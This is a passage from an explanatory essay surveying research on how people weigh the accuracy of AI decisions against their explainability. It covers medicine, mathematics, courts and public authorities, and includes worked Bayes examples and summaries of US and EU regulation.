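Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021) tested for this kind of mistake in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*. Participants rated how well they understood the way a doctor or an algorithm makes a medical decision, such as identifying skin cancer, then explained the process and rated their understanding again. Explaining it lowered their ratings more for the doctor than for the algorithm, which suggests that they had overestimated how well they understood the doctor. Feeling that they understood doctors better also made people less willing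 to use an algorithm, and brief explanations of how the algorithm worked made them more willing.

A patient may find a doctor's reasoning familiar without being able to describe it. This is a problem for anyone who asks AI to be as understandable as a human professional, because people overestimate how well they understand professionals.

### When people prefer the algorithm

In the experiments reported in *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), people made estimates, such as how popular a song would become, and could revise them after receiving advice. By contrast, these people moved further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on the algorithm less than the public did, and were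 less accurate as a result.

Earlier evidence was also mixed. Logg and colleagues cite studies in which people relied more on friends than on algorithms to recommend books, films and jokes. In another, people who imagined being patients were more likely to follow a recommendation to have an operation if it came from a doctor than if it came from a computer. But in research on logic problems, people agreed more with the same argument when they thought it came from a computer.

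Findings of algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation conflict less than their names suggest. Dietvorst and colleagues report that most participants in their 2015 experiments who had no information about the model's performance chose to use it. People seem to start with a fairly good opinion of algorithms and lose it when they see errors. The way people are allowed to use the advice matters too. Logg and colleagues let people move part of the way towards the advice, while the 2015 experiments made them use either the model or a human for every forecast. In the 2016 experiments, letting people adjust the forecasts even slightly removed much of the resistance.

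The algorithms in these forecasting studies supplied only numbers. A language model can also discuss its mistake, give a reason for it and offer a new answer, so people may forgive its errors more readily, as they would a person's. Participants who believed that humans learn from mistakes might believe the same of a chatbot that promises to do better, whether or not it can. The forecasting experiments didn't test this.

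### When reasoning is good evidence

Suppose an advisor answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient needs an operation, and a doctor knows only that advice of this kind is right 70% of the time. The reasoning looks sound for 90% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 pieces of advice, 700 are right, and 630 of those come with sound-looking reasoning. So do 150 of the 300 wrong ones. Bayes' rule, which gives the chance that something is true after new evidence, divides the 630 by all 780 cases in which the reasoning looks sound:

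P(right | sound-looking) = (0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.63 / 0.78 ≈ 0.81

When the reasoning looks unsound, the advice is right in only 70 of 220 cases, or 32%, so the doctor should do the opposite. A doctor who follows this rule makes the right decision in 780 of 1,000 cases, compared with 700 for one who always follows the advice.

Now suppose that the advisor has been right in 90% of a large number of similar cases. If the reasoning looks sound at the same rates as before for right and wrong answers, then in 1,000 cases it looks unsound for 90 of the 900 right answers and 50 of the 100 wrong ones. Advice with unsound-looking reasoning is therefore still right 64% of the time. A doctor who rejected only that advice would be right in 860 cases, compared with 900 for one who always followed the advisor. If the advisor's record is above about 83%, the reasoning shouldn't change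 a yes-or-no decision, though the doctor could still use it to choose which cases deserve a second test.

The reasoning becomes useful again when a new case differs from the ones in the record. Suppose the hospital starts using a different scanner, and the doctor thinks there is an even chance that the record still applies. If it doesn't, the advisor is right only half the time. The chance that its advice is right is now 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7, the same as at the start, so the doctor should again reject advice with unsound-looking reasoning. Rudin's X-ray network, which had learned to use the word "portable", is a real example of a good record failing to carry over.

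| What the doctor knows | Chance the advice is right | If the reasoning looks sound | If it looks unsound | Right decisions per 1,000 from rejecting unsound-looking advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice of this kind is right 70% of the time | 70% | 81% | 32% | 780 (80 more than always following) |
| The advisor was right in 90% of similar cases | 90% | 94% | 64% | 860 (40 fewer) |
| The 90% record has an even chance of applying | 70% | 81% | 32% | 780 (80 more) |

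This depends on the reader's ability to tell good reasoning from bad. If wrong answers came with sound-looking reasoning 90% of the time, as right ones do, reading it would leave the chance that the advice is right at 70%. Reasoning from an advisor that writes equally persuasively whether it is right or wrong would be just as uninformative. The illusion of understanding can also mislead people. A doctor who believes that only 10% of wrong answers come with sound-looking reasoning will think the advice is 95% likely to be right when the true figure is 81%.

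The example does not justify the participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments who abandoned the model. Those who had practised with both sets of forecasts had a relevant record, because the new cases came from the same pool as the practice ones, and they had no reasoning from the model to weigh against it. Fifteen rounds is a short record, but for most of these people it favoured the model. Patients and investors often have no record they can trust, or have a case that may be unusual, so it makes more sense for them to look at the reasoning.

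### Uses of reasons besides accuracy

Someone who wants to contest a decision needs to know what it was based on. A rejected loan applicant who knows only that the bank is right 90% of the time can't tell whether she is among the other 10%. If she learns that the bank counted a debt she has already repaid, she can prove the mistake. Wanting to know the reasons is often a concern for accuracy, because appeals correct mistakes, but not always. Suppose appeals lead the bank to approve ten good borrowers it had wrongly refused and ten bad ones it had rightly refused. Its error rate hasn't changed, but the ten good borrowers would still say they had a right to be heard.

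Reasons also help people assign responsibility. When a patient receives the wrong dose, the hospital has to find out whether a nurse entered the wrong weight, the software miscalculated or a doctor ignored a warning. The system's past record shows how often errors happen, but not what caused this one. The reasons given have to be the ones that actually produced the advice, because a plausible but false account could put the blame on the wrong person.

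People also want reasons so that they can learn from them. A trainee who follows an excellent advisor for ten years will make good decisions in that time, but may not know what to do when the system is down or a new kind of case comes along. Some jurors in van der Veer and colleagues' study worried that doctors would lose their skills in this way. In medicine, this motive is hard to separate from a concern for accuracy, because people who ask for reasons may also doubt the answer, whereas in mathematics a computer can sometimes remove that doubt.

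### Mathematicians and machine-checked proofs

In a formal proof, every step is written in a language that a program can check. According to The Stanford Daily's *‘Like space aliens landing’*, mathematicians working with an AI model called Gauss formally verified Maryna Viazovska's prize-winning proofs in February 2026. Humans found those proofs, but the same method can check a proof found by an AI system. A reader can then be confident that every step is valid without understanding why the theorem is true.

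In September 2026, Viazovska and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). The declaration came a week after AI solved one of the field's biggest open problems, as Howlett (2026) reported in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*. The signatories accept that AI can solve major problems but object to AI companies using such problems as a benchmark, because they see solving them as "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding.

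In their account, a famous problem is useful because solving it has required new ideas. Other mathematicians then discuss and simplify the solution until it is clear enough for a textbook, and students develop their skills on problems of their own. If AI companies announce solutions faster than anyone can absorb them, mathematics may lose the people who pass ideas on, even though it gains true statements.

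This is good evidence that some experts want understanding for its own sake, since better checking wouldn't resolve that complaint. The declaration doesn't call for rejecting correct proofs that experts don't understand, so it isn't evidence that they would do so. The signatories also raise concerns about credit and plagiarism, which would remain even if everyone understood the proofs.

Mathematicians disagree about how much understanding matters. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, points out that mathematicians already use theorems they haven't fully digested. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. He argues that building on formally verified machine proofs gives mathematicians more tools. This is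 a strong reply to the view that each user must understand a result, but a weaker one to the signatories, who worry about whether a community will still understand it.

In the other response, the postdoctoral researcher M. Levent Doğan agrees that understanding matters more than results, but says that universities have long rewarded the opposite. He argues that because they judge young researchers by their publication lists, they can hardly blame machines for producing results efficiently. By Doğan's count, the declaration had more than 7,200 signatories within five days. That shows wide support, but people risk nothing by signing, while the hiring practices he describes are closer to a choice with consequences for those who make it.

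In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) says that mathematicians fall along a spectrum, from those who solve problems in order to understand to those who seek understanding in order to solve problems. He counts himself among those whose temperament the declaration might seem to imply is wrong. The second group could have less need to understand if machines solve the problems.

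The economist Tyler Cowen expects a similar loss in his own field. In *The mathematicians rebel against AI* (Cowen, 2026), he writes that fewer economists may carry the field's characteristic ways of thinking in their heads once AI can supply the right answer. He finds this disturbing and admits that much of his own status depends on those ways of thinking, but he still expects enormous benefits for economics.

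Some of what mathematicians value can't come from an explanation. At about 11, Gowers tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no two positive whole-number nth powers add up to another when n is greater than 2. He wrote out the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those, and eventually noticed that repeating this with nth powers always leads to a constant, n! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n). When he later studied such sequences at school, he understood them much better because he had discovered them himself. If an AI system had explained the fact to him in a minute, he would have missed the hours of playing with it that he credits for his understanding.

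Gowers also leads a group in Cambridge that tried to make computers prove interesting theorems by first working out how humans prove them. Language models can now prove such theorems without the group's insights, which has removed one of the main motives for its work, but he still thinks it is worth finding out how humans do it.

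## Patients and clinicians

The citizens' juries voted overwhelmingly for accuracy in medicine. In larger surveys, patients also care how well a medical AI system performs, but people want a doctor involved too, sometimes more than they want extra accuracy. Clinicians say they trust AI more when they understand it. In experiments, though, explanations only sometimes improve their decisions, and clinicians often keep to their own judgment when it conflicts with an accurate system's advice.

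### What patients look for

In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientist Ana Bracic and colleagues asked 3,000 US adults to imagine having a rash that could be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. In each imagined visit to a medical facility, a booth photographed the rash and an AI system made an initial diagnosis. Each participant saw six pairs of visits and chose one from each pair, for a total of 36,000 visits. The visits varied at random in six ways, including how well the AI performed, whether a clinician was present and who had approved the system.

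The researchers calculated an average marginal component effect for each feature, which is the change in the chance that people choose a visit when that feature changes, averaged over all the other features. Having a clinician present had an effect of 0.184. People always chose between two visits, so an effect of this size means they chose about 59% of the visits with a clinician and 41% of those without.

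| Feature | Compared with | Change in the chance of choosing the visit |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +0.325 |
| AI as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +0.248 |
| AI as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | +0.191 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | +0.184 |
| Representative training data | No information about the data | +0.119 |
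| Approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | No FDA approval | +0.111 |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic | No such certification | +0.111 |
| Certification by the local hospital | No such certification | +0.078 |

Performance had the largest effect, but more than half of it came from reaching the level of a general practitioner. Going from there to better than a specialist added only 0.134, less than a clinician's presence did. Bracic and colleagues didn't test whether the effects add up, but if they do, an AI at the level of a general practitioner with a clinician present (0.191 + 0.184 = 0.375) would be slightly more popular than a better-than-specialist AI on its own (0.325). If people want a clinician mainly as a safeguard against a bad system, a clinician's presence would matter less when the AI performs at least as well as a general practitioner, and the order could reverse.

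It is also unclear why people want the clinician. They may expect her to catch the AI's mistakes, though nobody told them how often she would, and Bracic and colleagues warn that clinicians have a limited ability to oversee AI. They may also want someone to talk to. A clinician can explain a diagnosis, and part of the 0.184 may reflect that, but the survey didn't vary explanations, so it can't show how much patients value them.

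Patients in another survey had similar priorities. In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (Zhu, 2026), 340 US patients compared labels for a smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat. Regulatory approval, high performance, oversight by a health care provider and a benefit over usual care each made people 13 to 18 percentage points more likely to accept the app. The labels covered eight topics that patients in earlier research had connected with their trust in AI, and these didn't include how the app reaches its conclusions.

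In *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021) asked 1,027 Danish adults to choose 12 times among three hospital AI systems, with the option of rejecting all three. The most important feature was whether a physician or the system was responsible for the final decision, which accounted for 46.8% of the weight in their choices. Explanation accounted for 27.3%, testing for discrimination 14.8% and performance only 6.6%.

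Performance mattered so little partly because even the worst system offered was as good as a physician, as Ploug and colleagues acknowledge. But explanations clearly mattered more than any improvement beyond a physician's level. On the researchers' scale for scoring each feature, an explanation as good as a physician's scored 1.94 points higher than no explanation, while performance "significantly better" than a physician's scored 0.59 points higher than equal performance. Even an explanation worse than a physician's scored 0.57 points higher than none.

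The Danish and American results are more similar than they first appear. If we leave out AI that is worse than a general practitioner, the Americans also cared more about having a clinician (0.184) than about further gains in performance (0.134). Many patients seem to treat a doctor's accuracy as a minimum, and once a system meets it, they care more about who is in charge than about further accuracy.

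Some patients may be satisfied if their doctor understands the system. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* reports that in Haggenmüller and colleagues' dermatology survey, 41.6% of patients said they wouldn't rely on AI if neither they nor their clinician could trace how it reached its decisions.

### The fear of being treated as an average case

People may want a doctor because they doubt that a program will take into account what is particular about them. *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) calls this worry uniqueness neglect. In its experiments, people were less likely to use health care from an AI provider than from a human one, and would pay less for it. According to a summary by NYU Stern, Bonezzi's business school, this resistance disappeared when a physician also gave input, and describing the care as personalised seemed to reduce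 it.

Patients' worry about AI advice is partly about accuracy. A patient with an unusual condition has good reason to doubt that a system's average success rate applies to her. But most people can't be unusual in ways that matter to a diagnosis, and the average already includes the unusual patients researchers tested the system on.

Better performance can overcome the resistance. In *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider provided the AI is better than the human*, Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) reanalysed the data and found that people preferred the human only when both providers had equally good records. When people knew that the AI did better, they clearly preferred it. The original researchers replied in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision process* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2020) that they had only claimed that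 people resist AI when all else is equal, as one consideration among several. The two sides agree on the main point but leave open how much better an AI has to be.

People resisted AI more when the choice was more realistic. In *Diverse patients’ attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, Robertson, Woods and colleagues (2023) asked 2,675 US adults whether they would go to a specialist or an AI clinic to find out if they had leukaemia or, in another version, sleep apnoea. After weighting to match the US population, 52.9% chose the specialist. Some participants also read that their own doctor said studies had proved the AI more accurate than specialists. This raised the odds of choosing the AI clinic by 48%. The share choosing it rose from roughly 42% to 52%, so nearly half still chose the specialist.

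Robertson and colleagues also tried two ways of making the AI clinic more personal. Offering a 45-minute interview with a counsellor trained to listen to the patient raised the odds of choosing the AI clinic by 27%. Saying that the AI would use 36 measurements to tailor its advice had no significant effect. If people mainly feared that the program would overlook something about them, the 36 measurements should have reassured them. The result fits better with research on procedural justice, which has found that people want a chance to speak. However, the two effects are close enough that the difference between them could be due to chance.

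In some versions, the patient's doctor promised to explain the results and take them into account. This didn't make people choose the AI more often, which was the finding that most surprised Robertson and colleagues. But the doctor made the same promise about the specialist's results, so it gave people no reason to prefer the AI. The doctor also promised to explain only the results, not how the AI had reached them. The finding is therefore only weak evidence that patients don't care about explanations.

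Patients also care how a doctor uses AI. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026), 489 people in Germany imagined visits to an eye doctor. They trusted the doctor's decisions less when the AI had suggested a diagnosis than when it had only highlighted features in the images (5.00 versus 5.37 on a seven-point scale), but they were about equally willing to follow the advice. In a second experiment with 570 people, the difference in trust disappeared when the doctor examined the images before looking at the AI's suggestion. In their written answers, participants worried that a mistake by the AI would bias the doctor.

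Some people may simply dislike AI. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, asked 1,276 adults to rate physicians. Participants rated a physician who used AI for diagnosis as less competent than one described without mention of AI (3.66 against 3.85), and were less willing to make an appointment. They also gave lower ratings to a physician who used AI only for administration, which has little to do with how physicians reach a diagnosis.

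### What clinicians say and what they do

In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, most of them in intensive or emergency care. Of these, 79% agreed that understanding an AI system's outputs increases trust. For stable patients, 75% said they would trust AI, compared with 44% for critically ill patients. The sample was small and self-selected, and 61% had never used AI in their clinical work, so many were describing how they expected to react.

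The experimental evidence is less clear. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies of health professionals using AI advice. Explanations improved the professionals' performance in five of the 13 studies that measured this effect, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. Their effect on trust and similar attitudes was just as mixed. The clinicians at Emory may be right that understanding a system makes them trust it more, but more trust improves decisions only if the advice they accept is correct.

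Clinicians often reject advice that conflicts with their own view. Jackson and colleagues cite two studies of AI used in hospitals, one on preventing blood clots in children and one on emergency triage, in which clinicians rejected such advice and patients' outcomes didn't change. They also cite a 2024 study of radiologists by Yu, Agarwal and colleagues, in which AI advice on chest X-rays didn't improve diagnosis. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, access to a chatbot didn't improve physicians' diagnoses, although the chatbot did better than the physicians. These results show that an accurate advisor isn't enough to improve diagnoses or outcomes, but an average effect of zero doesn't prove that clinicians ignored good advice, because AI may help some of them and mislead others.

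Suppose the two advisors in the opening hospital example are a doctor, who gets 80% of yes-or-no diagnoses right, and an AI system, which gets 90% right. If they err independently, they will disagree about 260 of every 1,000 patients. The doctor would halve her errors by always deferring to the AI. To do better, she has to pick the right side in more than 69% of the disagreements. An explanation is useful to her if it helps her do so.

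In five of the ten studies that compared clinicians by experience, experts followed AI advice less often than less experienced colleagues. The other five found no clear pattern. Two studies found that experts were also less likely to follow wrong advice. Jackson and colleagues think this caution is often reasonable, because an expert has less to gain from AI and more to lose from its mistakes. That is true only if the expert is about as good as the system.

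The procedure that reassures patients may not produce the best diagnoses. German participants in Schaffernak and colleagues' experiment trusted a doctor more if she formed her own view before looking at the AI's. In the only study in Jackson and colleagues' review that tested the order, clinicians did better when they saw the AI's advice first. One study doesn't settle the matter, but a hospital that chooses the order patients prefer should check whether it reduces accuracy.

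### How well diagnostic AI performs now

The ten-point gap between doctor and machine in the example above is small by current standards. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI models act as a panel of doctors, proposing and debating diagnoses. The system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system was right in 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the physicians.

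In cases like these, a patient who insists on an unaided generalist gives up far more than the few percentage points of accuracy that usually separate black-box models from interpretable ones on structured data.

However, the comparison put the physicians at a disadvantage. As Park (2026) notes in the Korean news report *Better than a Doctor*, specialists or teams would normally handle cases as difficult as the 304 from the journal. The results also provide little evidence of how much a physician would gain from using the system, because the main comparison was between the AI and physicians working without it.

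Simulated cases also leave out much of a doctor's work. Somebody has already examined the patient and written down the findings, whereas a real patient may forget a symptom or be too embarrassed to mention it. Published cases usually end in a definite diagnosis, so they are a poor test of how a system treats people with nothing seriously wrong, who could be harmed by unnecessary tests. A correct diagnosis helps only if the right treatment follows, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study with real patients.

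### Do doctors need to know why advice works?

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London argued that doctors shouldn't give up accuracy for a system that is easier to understand. Medicine already relies on treatments that work for unknown reasons. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. London thinks theories about how diseases and treatments work are often less reliable than careful testing. Less accurate models cause avoidable illness and death, so he calls a blanket preference for simpler ones a "lethal prejudice" unless there is good reason to expect benefits that make up for the errors.

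Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, reply that patients benefit from an accurate system only if doctors use it well. Suppose doctors working alone are right 75% of the time, a black box 90% and an interpretable system 85%. If every doctor follows the interpretable system, 85% of patients get the right diagnosis. The black box does better only if more than two-thirds of doctors follow it.

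This is a good reason for a hospital to find out what its doctors will accept. But as Hatherley and colleagues recognise, the argument holds even if the doctors are merely prejudiced. People can also change their minds. Evidence of accuracy persuaded some participants in Robertson and colleagues' survey, and Jackson and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians trusted a system more after seeing its performance figures.

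Hatherley and colleagues also think that doctors can be right to prefer an interpretable system. They cite interviews in which some pathologists wanted AI only to point out suspicious areas for them to examine themselves. A pathologist who works this way may gain more from knowing why the AI marked an area than from a small improvement in accuracy. It is harder to say whether interpretable systems lead to better decisions in general. Explanations improved performance in only five of the 13 experiments that Jackson and colleagues counted, but those experiments covered many kinds of explanation. Like Rudin, Hatherley and colleagues distrust explanations that a second program adds to a black box.

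Other critics object to London's comparison with drugs. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 papers on the subject and found no consensus. One objection it quotes is that a drug tested in one hospital will usually work in the next, but an AI system may not. A model for detecting diabetic eye disease had outperformed specialists during development, but it couldn't grade many of the images from a poorly lit hospital in Thailand.

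Blackman and Veerapen answer that a doctor can guard against this without an explanation of each output by checking whether the patient resembles the people in the training data. They add that a wrong answer can come with a sensible explanation. This is fair, but a doctor can check only the characteristics that developers thought to record. The failure in Thailand was obvious, whereas an explanation would be more useful for a system like Rudin's X-ray network, which kept producing normal-looking answers for a bad reason.

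The comparison with drugs also sets a higher standard than most AI systems have met. A good drug trial measures what happens to patients who take the drug, while Microsoft's study measured whether the system named the right disease. London's argument is therefore strong for a black box that has improved patients' health in trials but weaker for one that has only done well on test cases. Hatherley and colleagues wrote in 2023 that even the most accurate systems lacked evidence that they improved patients' health. Both sides judge a system by what it does for patients, so a trial that gave some doctors a black box and others an interpretable system could resolve much of their disagreement.

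### What US regulators ask for

US law encourages developers to let clinicians review the basis for an AI system's advice, but doesn't always require it. In 2016, Congress exempted some software from regulation as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. To qualify, software must work with medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines, and can't analyse medical images or signals. It must support a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that he or she doesn't rely primarily on them.

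To meet this last criterion, according to the National Law Review, developers should describe the software's inputs and explain its methods, data sources, validation and limitations in plain language. The output should also include patient-specific information. Much of this is about how developers built and tested the software, which is close to what Blackman and Veerapen recommend. A doctor could have all of it without knowing exactly how a complex model weighed one patient's symptoms.

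Software that fails any of the criteria is still legal, but, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains, the FDA regulates it as a device. Bracic and colleagues report that the agency has authorised more than 1,000 AI devices. Some developers can therefore choose between showing clinicians the basis for the advice and submitting the system to the FDA's review of its safety and effectiveness, which resembles the choice between process and outcome. Others must go through the review. The booth in Bracic and colleagues' survey, for example, analyses a photograph, so it would count as a device however well it explained its diagnosis.

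Software for urgent decisions may not qualify for the exemption either. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says that the FDA now treats urgency as a reason a clinician may be unable to review the basis for a recommendation. The agency hasn't defined which decisions are time-critical. The guidance covers only software for health professionals, so it doesn't settle how the FDA would treat a chatbot that advises patients directly.

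The 2026 guidance is more lenient in one respect. Software previously had to offer a list of options to qualify. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the FDA will no longer enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A clinician who sees one option can't compare it with others on the screen, so she depends more on being able to review its basis. Jackson and colleagues found that clinicians often couldn't reliably tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

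## Courts, public authorities and legal advice

People rate human judges and officials as modestly fairer than AI ones. Giving specific reasons for a decision can close most of this gap, and people's ratings depend more on whether they get the result they want than on who decides. Part of the gap seems to come from a belief that AI is less accurate. Judges who see an algorithm's predictions often overrule them. In the best evidence from bail hearings, most judges do worse than the algorithm when they overrule it.

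### Human and AI judges

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) asked 1,710 Americans to read about a man called John Smith. In different versions, John wanted a refund for a camera with a smudged lens, wanted bail after the police found marijuana in his car, or was awaiting his sentence for manslaughter. He lost in every version. Participants read that the decision-maker, either a human or an algorithm, was very good at the job. John either had a hearing or didn't, and the decision-maker's reasoning either followed a flowchart that anyone could understand or was too complex to describe in simple terms. At a hearing before the algorithm, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words.

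Participants rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points less fair than the human's on a scale from 1 to 7. A hearing raised ratings by 0.30 points and understandable reasoning by 0.31. In a second experiment, with 5,086 people and only the bail case, the gap was 0.58 points. A hearing added 0.29 points and understandable reasoning 0.30, each about half the gap, so an algorithmic procedure with both features was rated about as fair as a human one with neither.

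That comparison favors the algorithm, because human judges can hold hearings too. In the second experiment, a hearing helped the human judge at least as much as it helped the algorithm, so the human stays about half a point ahead when both follow the same procedure. Chen and colleagues suggest that AI may be cheap enough to offer hearings where no human would. That is plausible for a dispute over a camera, but it would make less difference in a manslaughter case, where the defendant would normally get a hearing anyway.

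The gap didn't differ statistically significantly between the three decisions. It was 0.35 points for the refund, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for sentencing, which is the order one would expect if people mind an algorithm more when the decision calls for moral judgment.

Chen and colleagues also looked for the cause of the gap. They asked participants how often the decision-maker would be right, whether it had considered all the relevant facts, whether it understood John's perspective and whether John would feel he had been able to make his case. They used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate belief. In the bail experiment, beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29% of the gap, beliefs about thoroughness for 27%, beliefs about understanding John's perspective for 12%, and beliefs about whether John would feel he had made his case for only 2%.

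This supports Thibaut and Walker's view that people want a good procedure mainly because it leads to good results. Even the benefit of a hearing may be partly about accuracy, because participants read that it let the decision-maker assess John's credibility and emotions. If so, showing people that an algorithm is more accurate should shrink the gap, as Chen and colleagues expect. They didn't test this with accuracy figures, and the gap remained when they told participants that the algorithm predicted risks "to a very high degree of accuracy".

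The percentages are less certain than they look. Participants rated fairness before accuracy, so some may have disliked the algorithm for other reasons and then rated its accuracy lower to match. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis rests on a strong assumption they can't verify. But a general dislike would probably have affected all four beliefs, yet the belief about John's chance to speak explained almost nothing.

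In practice, courts and authorities mostly use AI to assist a human. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, compared four ways of dividing decisions between humans and machines in policing, school admissions and matching refugees with towns. People gave the highest fairness ratings to a human who used a machine's predictions as extra information, and the lowest to a machine that decided by itself. Ratings differed little between a human who did all the work and one who usually just followed the machine. Beliefs about accuracy again explained part of the pattern, as people seem to expect a human and a machine together to do better than either alone.

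### Reasons for a refusal

Authorities usually have to give reasons when they turn somebody down. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) tested which kinds of reasons people find fair. They showed 4,250 Germans three refusals: an Afghan asylum seeker couldn't move to a reception centre near his sister, a mother didn't get a bilingual daycare place for her daughter, and a psychology student didn't get into a master's programme. Each letter either carried an official's signature or stated that the decision was fully automated.

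The letters came in five kinds. In the daycare case, the first gave no reason, and the second gave only the empty reason that the authority had followed the applicable regulations. The third stated the abstract rule that places depend on the capacity of the chosen centres. The other two stated this rule and added a detail about the mother's own case. The causal letter said that the centres she had chosen were full, and the counterfactual letter said that she could have received an offer if she had considered centres further away.

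| Reason in the letter | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| Abstract rule | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| Counterfactual | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| Causal | +0.82 | +1.22 |

The table shows how much each type of reason raised fairness ratings on a seven-point scale, compared with no reason. Overall, participants rated automated decisions 0.42 points less fair than human ones. The difference was at least 0.47 points with no reason, an empty reason or an abstract rule, but only 0.21 with a counterfactual reason and 0.17 with a causal one. The regression implies that people find an automated refusal with a causal reason about 0.64 points fairer than a human refusal with no reason.

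These are effects of explanations, not of interpretability. The letters explained how the rules applied to the case but not how the software worked. The wording was the same for humans and machines, and the causal version resembles the justifications that European authorities already give.

A causal reason can also make the refusal itself look right. A mother who reads that the centres are full learns that a different official couldn't have given her a place there either. Henning and Langenbach averaged participants' ratings of the decision and of how the authority had treated the applicant. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.88, so participants hardly distinguished a fair process from a fair result.

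The effect of the empty reason is more worrying. Authorities always have to follow the applicable regulations, so an applicant learns nothing from a letter that mentions them, yet mentioning them raised ratings by more than a third of a point when a human had decided. In the university case, a human official's empty reason was rated about as highly as an individual one. Participants also couldn't check whether the individual reasons were true, so a false but specific reason would presumably have earned the same rating. An authority that only wanted to reduce complaints would have little incentive to give its real reasons.

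### What EU law requires

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that organisations base on the output of high-risk AI systems. The systems covered include some that assist judges, select students or assess people's credit. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Exceptions include systems that manage critical infrastructure.

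Under the Act as passed in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems. The proposal would not have changed the date for Article 86, but it would have delayed the rules that define which systems are high-risk. That delay could make the Article 86 right hard to use in the meantime.

As Henning and Langenbach noted about an earlier draft, the Act doesn't specify how organisations should provide the explanation. A university might argue that it has explained the main elements of a rejection by listing its admission criteria. The German results suggest that applicants would find such a list much less fair than an explanation of how the criteria applied to them. The article also doesn't require anyone to understand how the system combined its inputs, so an organisation might be able to comply while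 using a black box.

### Notices, appeals and good results

Companies often respond to worries about algorithms with notices, audits and appeals. Martin and Waldman (2022), in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, tested these measures in nine online surveys, each with 384 to 538 Americans. Participants read short descriptions of companies using algorithms to choose adverts or songs, remove videos, hire staff or pay insurance claims. They rated their agreement that the decision was legitimate from −100 (strongly disagree) to +100 (strongly agree).

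Results strongly affected participants' ratings. When participants learned only what the decision was and how it turned out, the average rating was 33 if the result was good for the person concerned and −4 if it was bad. The chance to appeal to a review board raised the average for bad results to 18 but hardly changed it for good ones, which makes sense because someone who has got the job has no reason to appeal.

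Those averages come from different surveys with different participants, so they may exaggerate the benefit of an appeal. In the survey that varied both results and procedures, an appeal scored only 8 points higher than a notice that a computer program had made the decision, while a bad result lowered ratings by 27 points. Audits, impact assessments and a professional hired to oversee the system scored at most 3 points above a notice, and sometimes several points below it. Perhaps people see these measures as a company checking itself, whereas an appeal can change the result.

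People also judge algorithms by the factors used to reach a decision. Among participants who read that the decision had partly depended on the person's race, the average rating was −34 even when the result was good, and an appeal raised it only to −25. Using the day of the week also lowered ratings sharply. People may not need to follow every step of an algorithm's reasoning, but they object strongly when it includes something they think should play no part.

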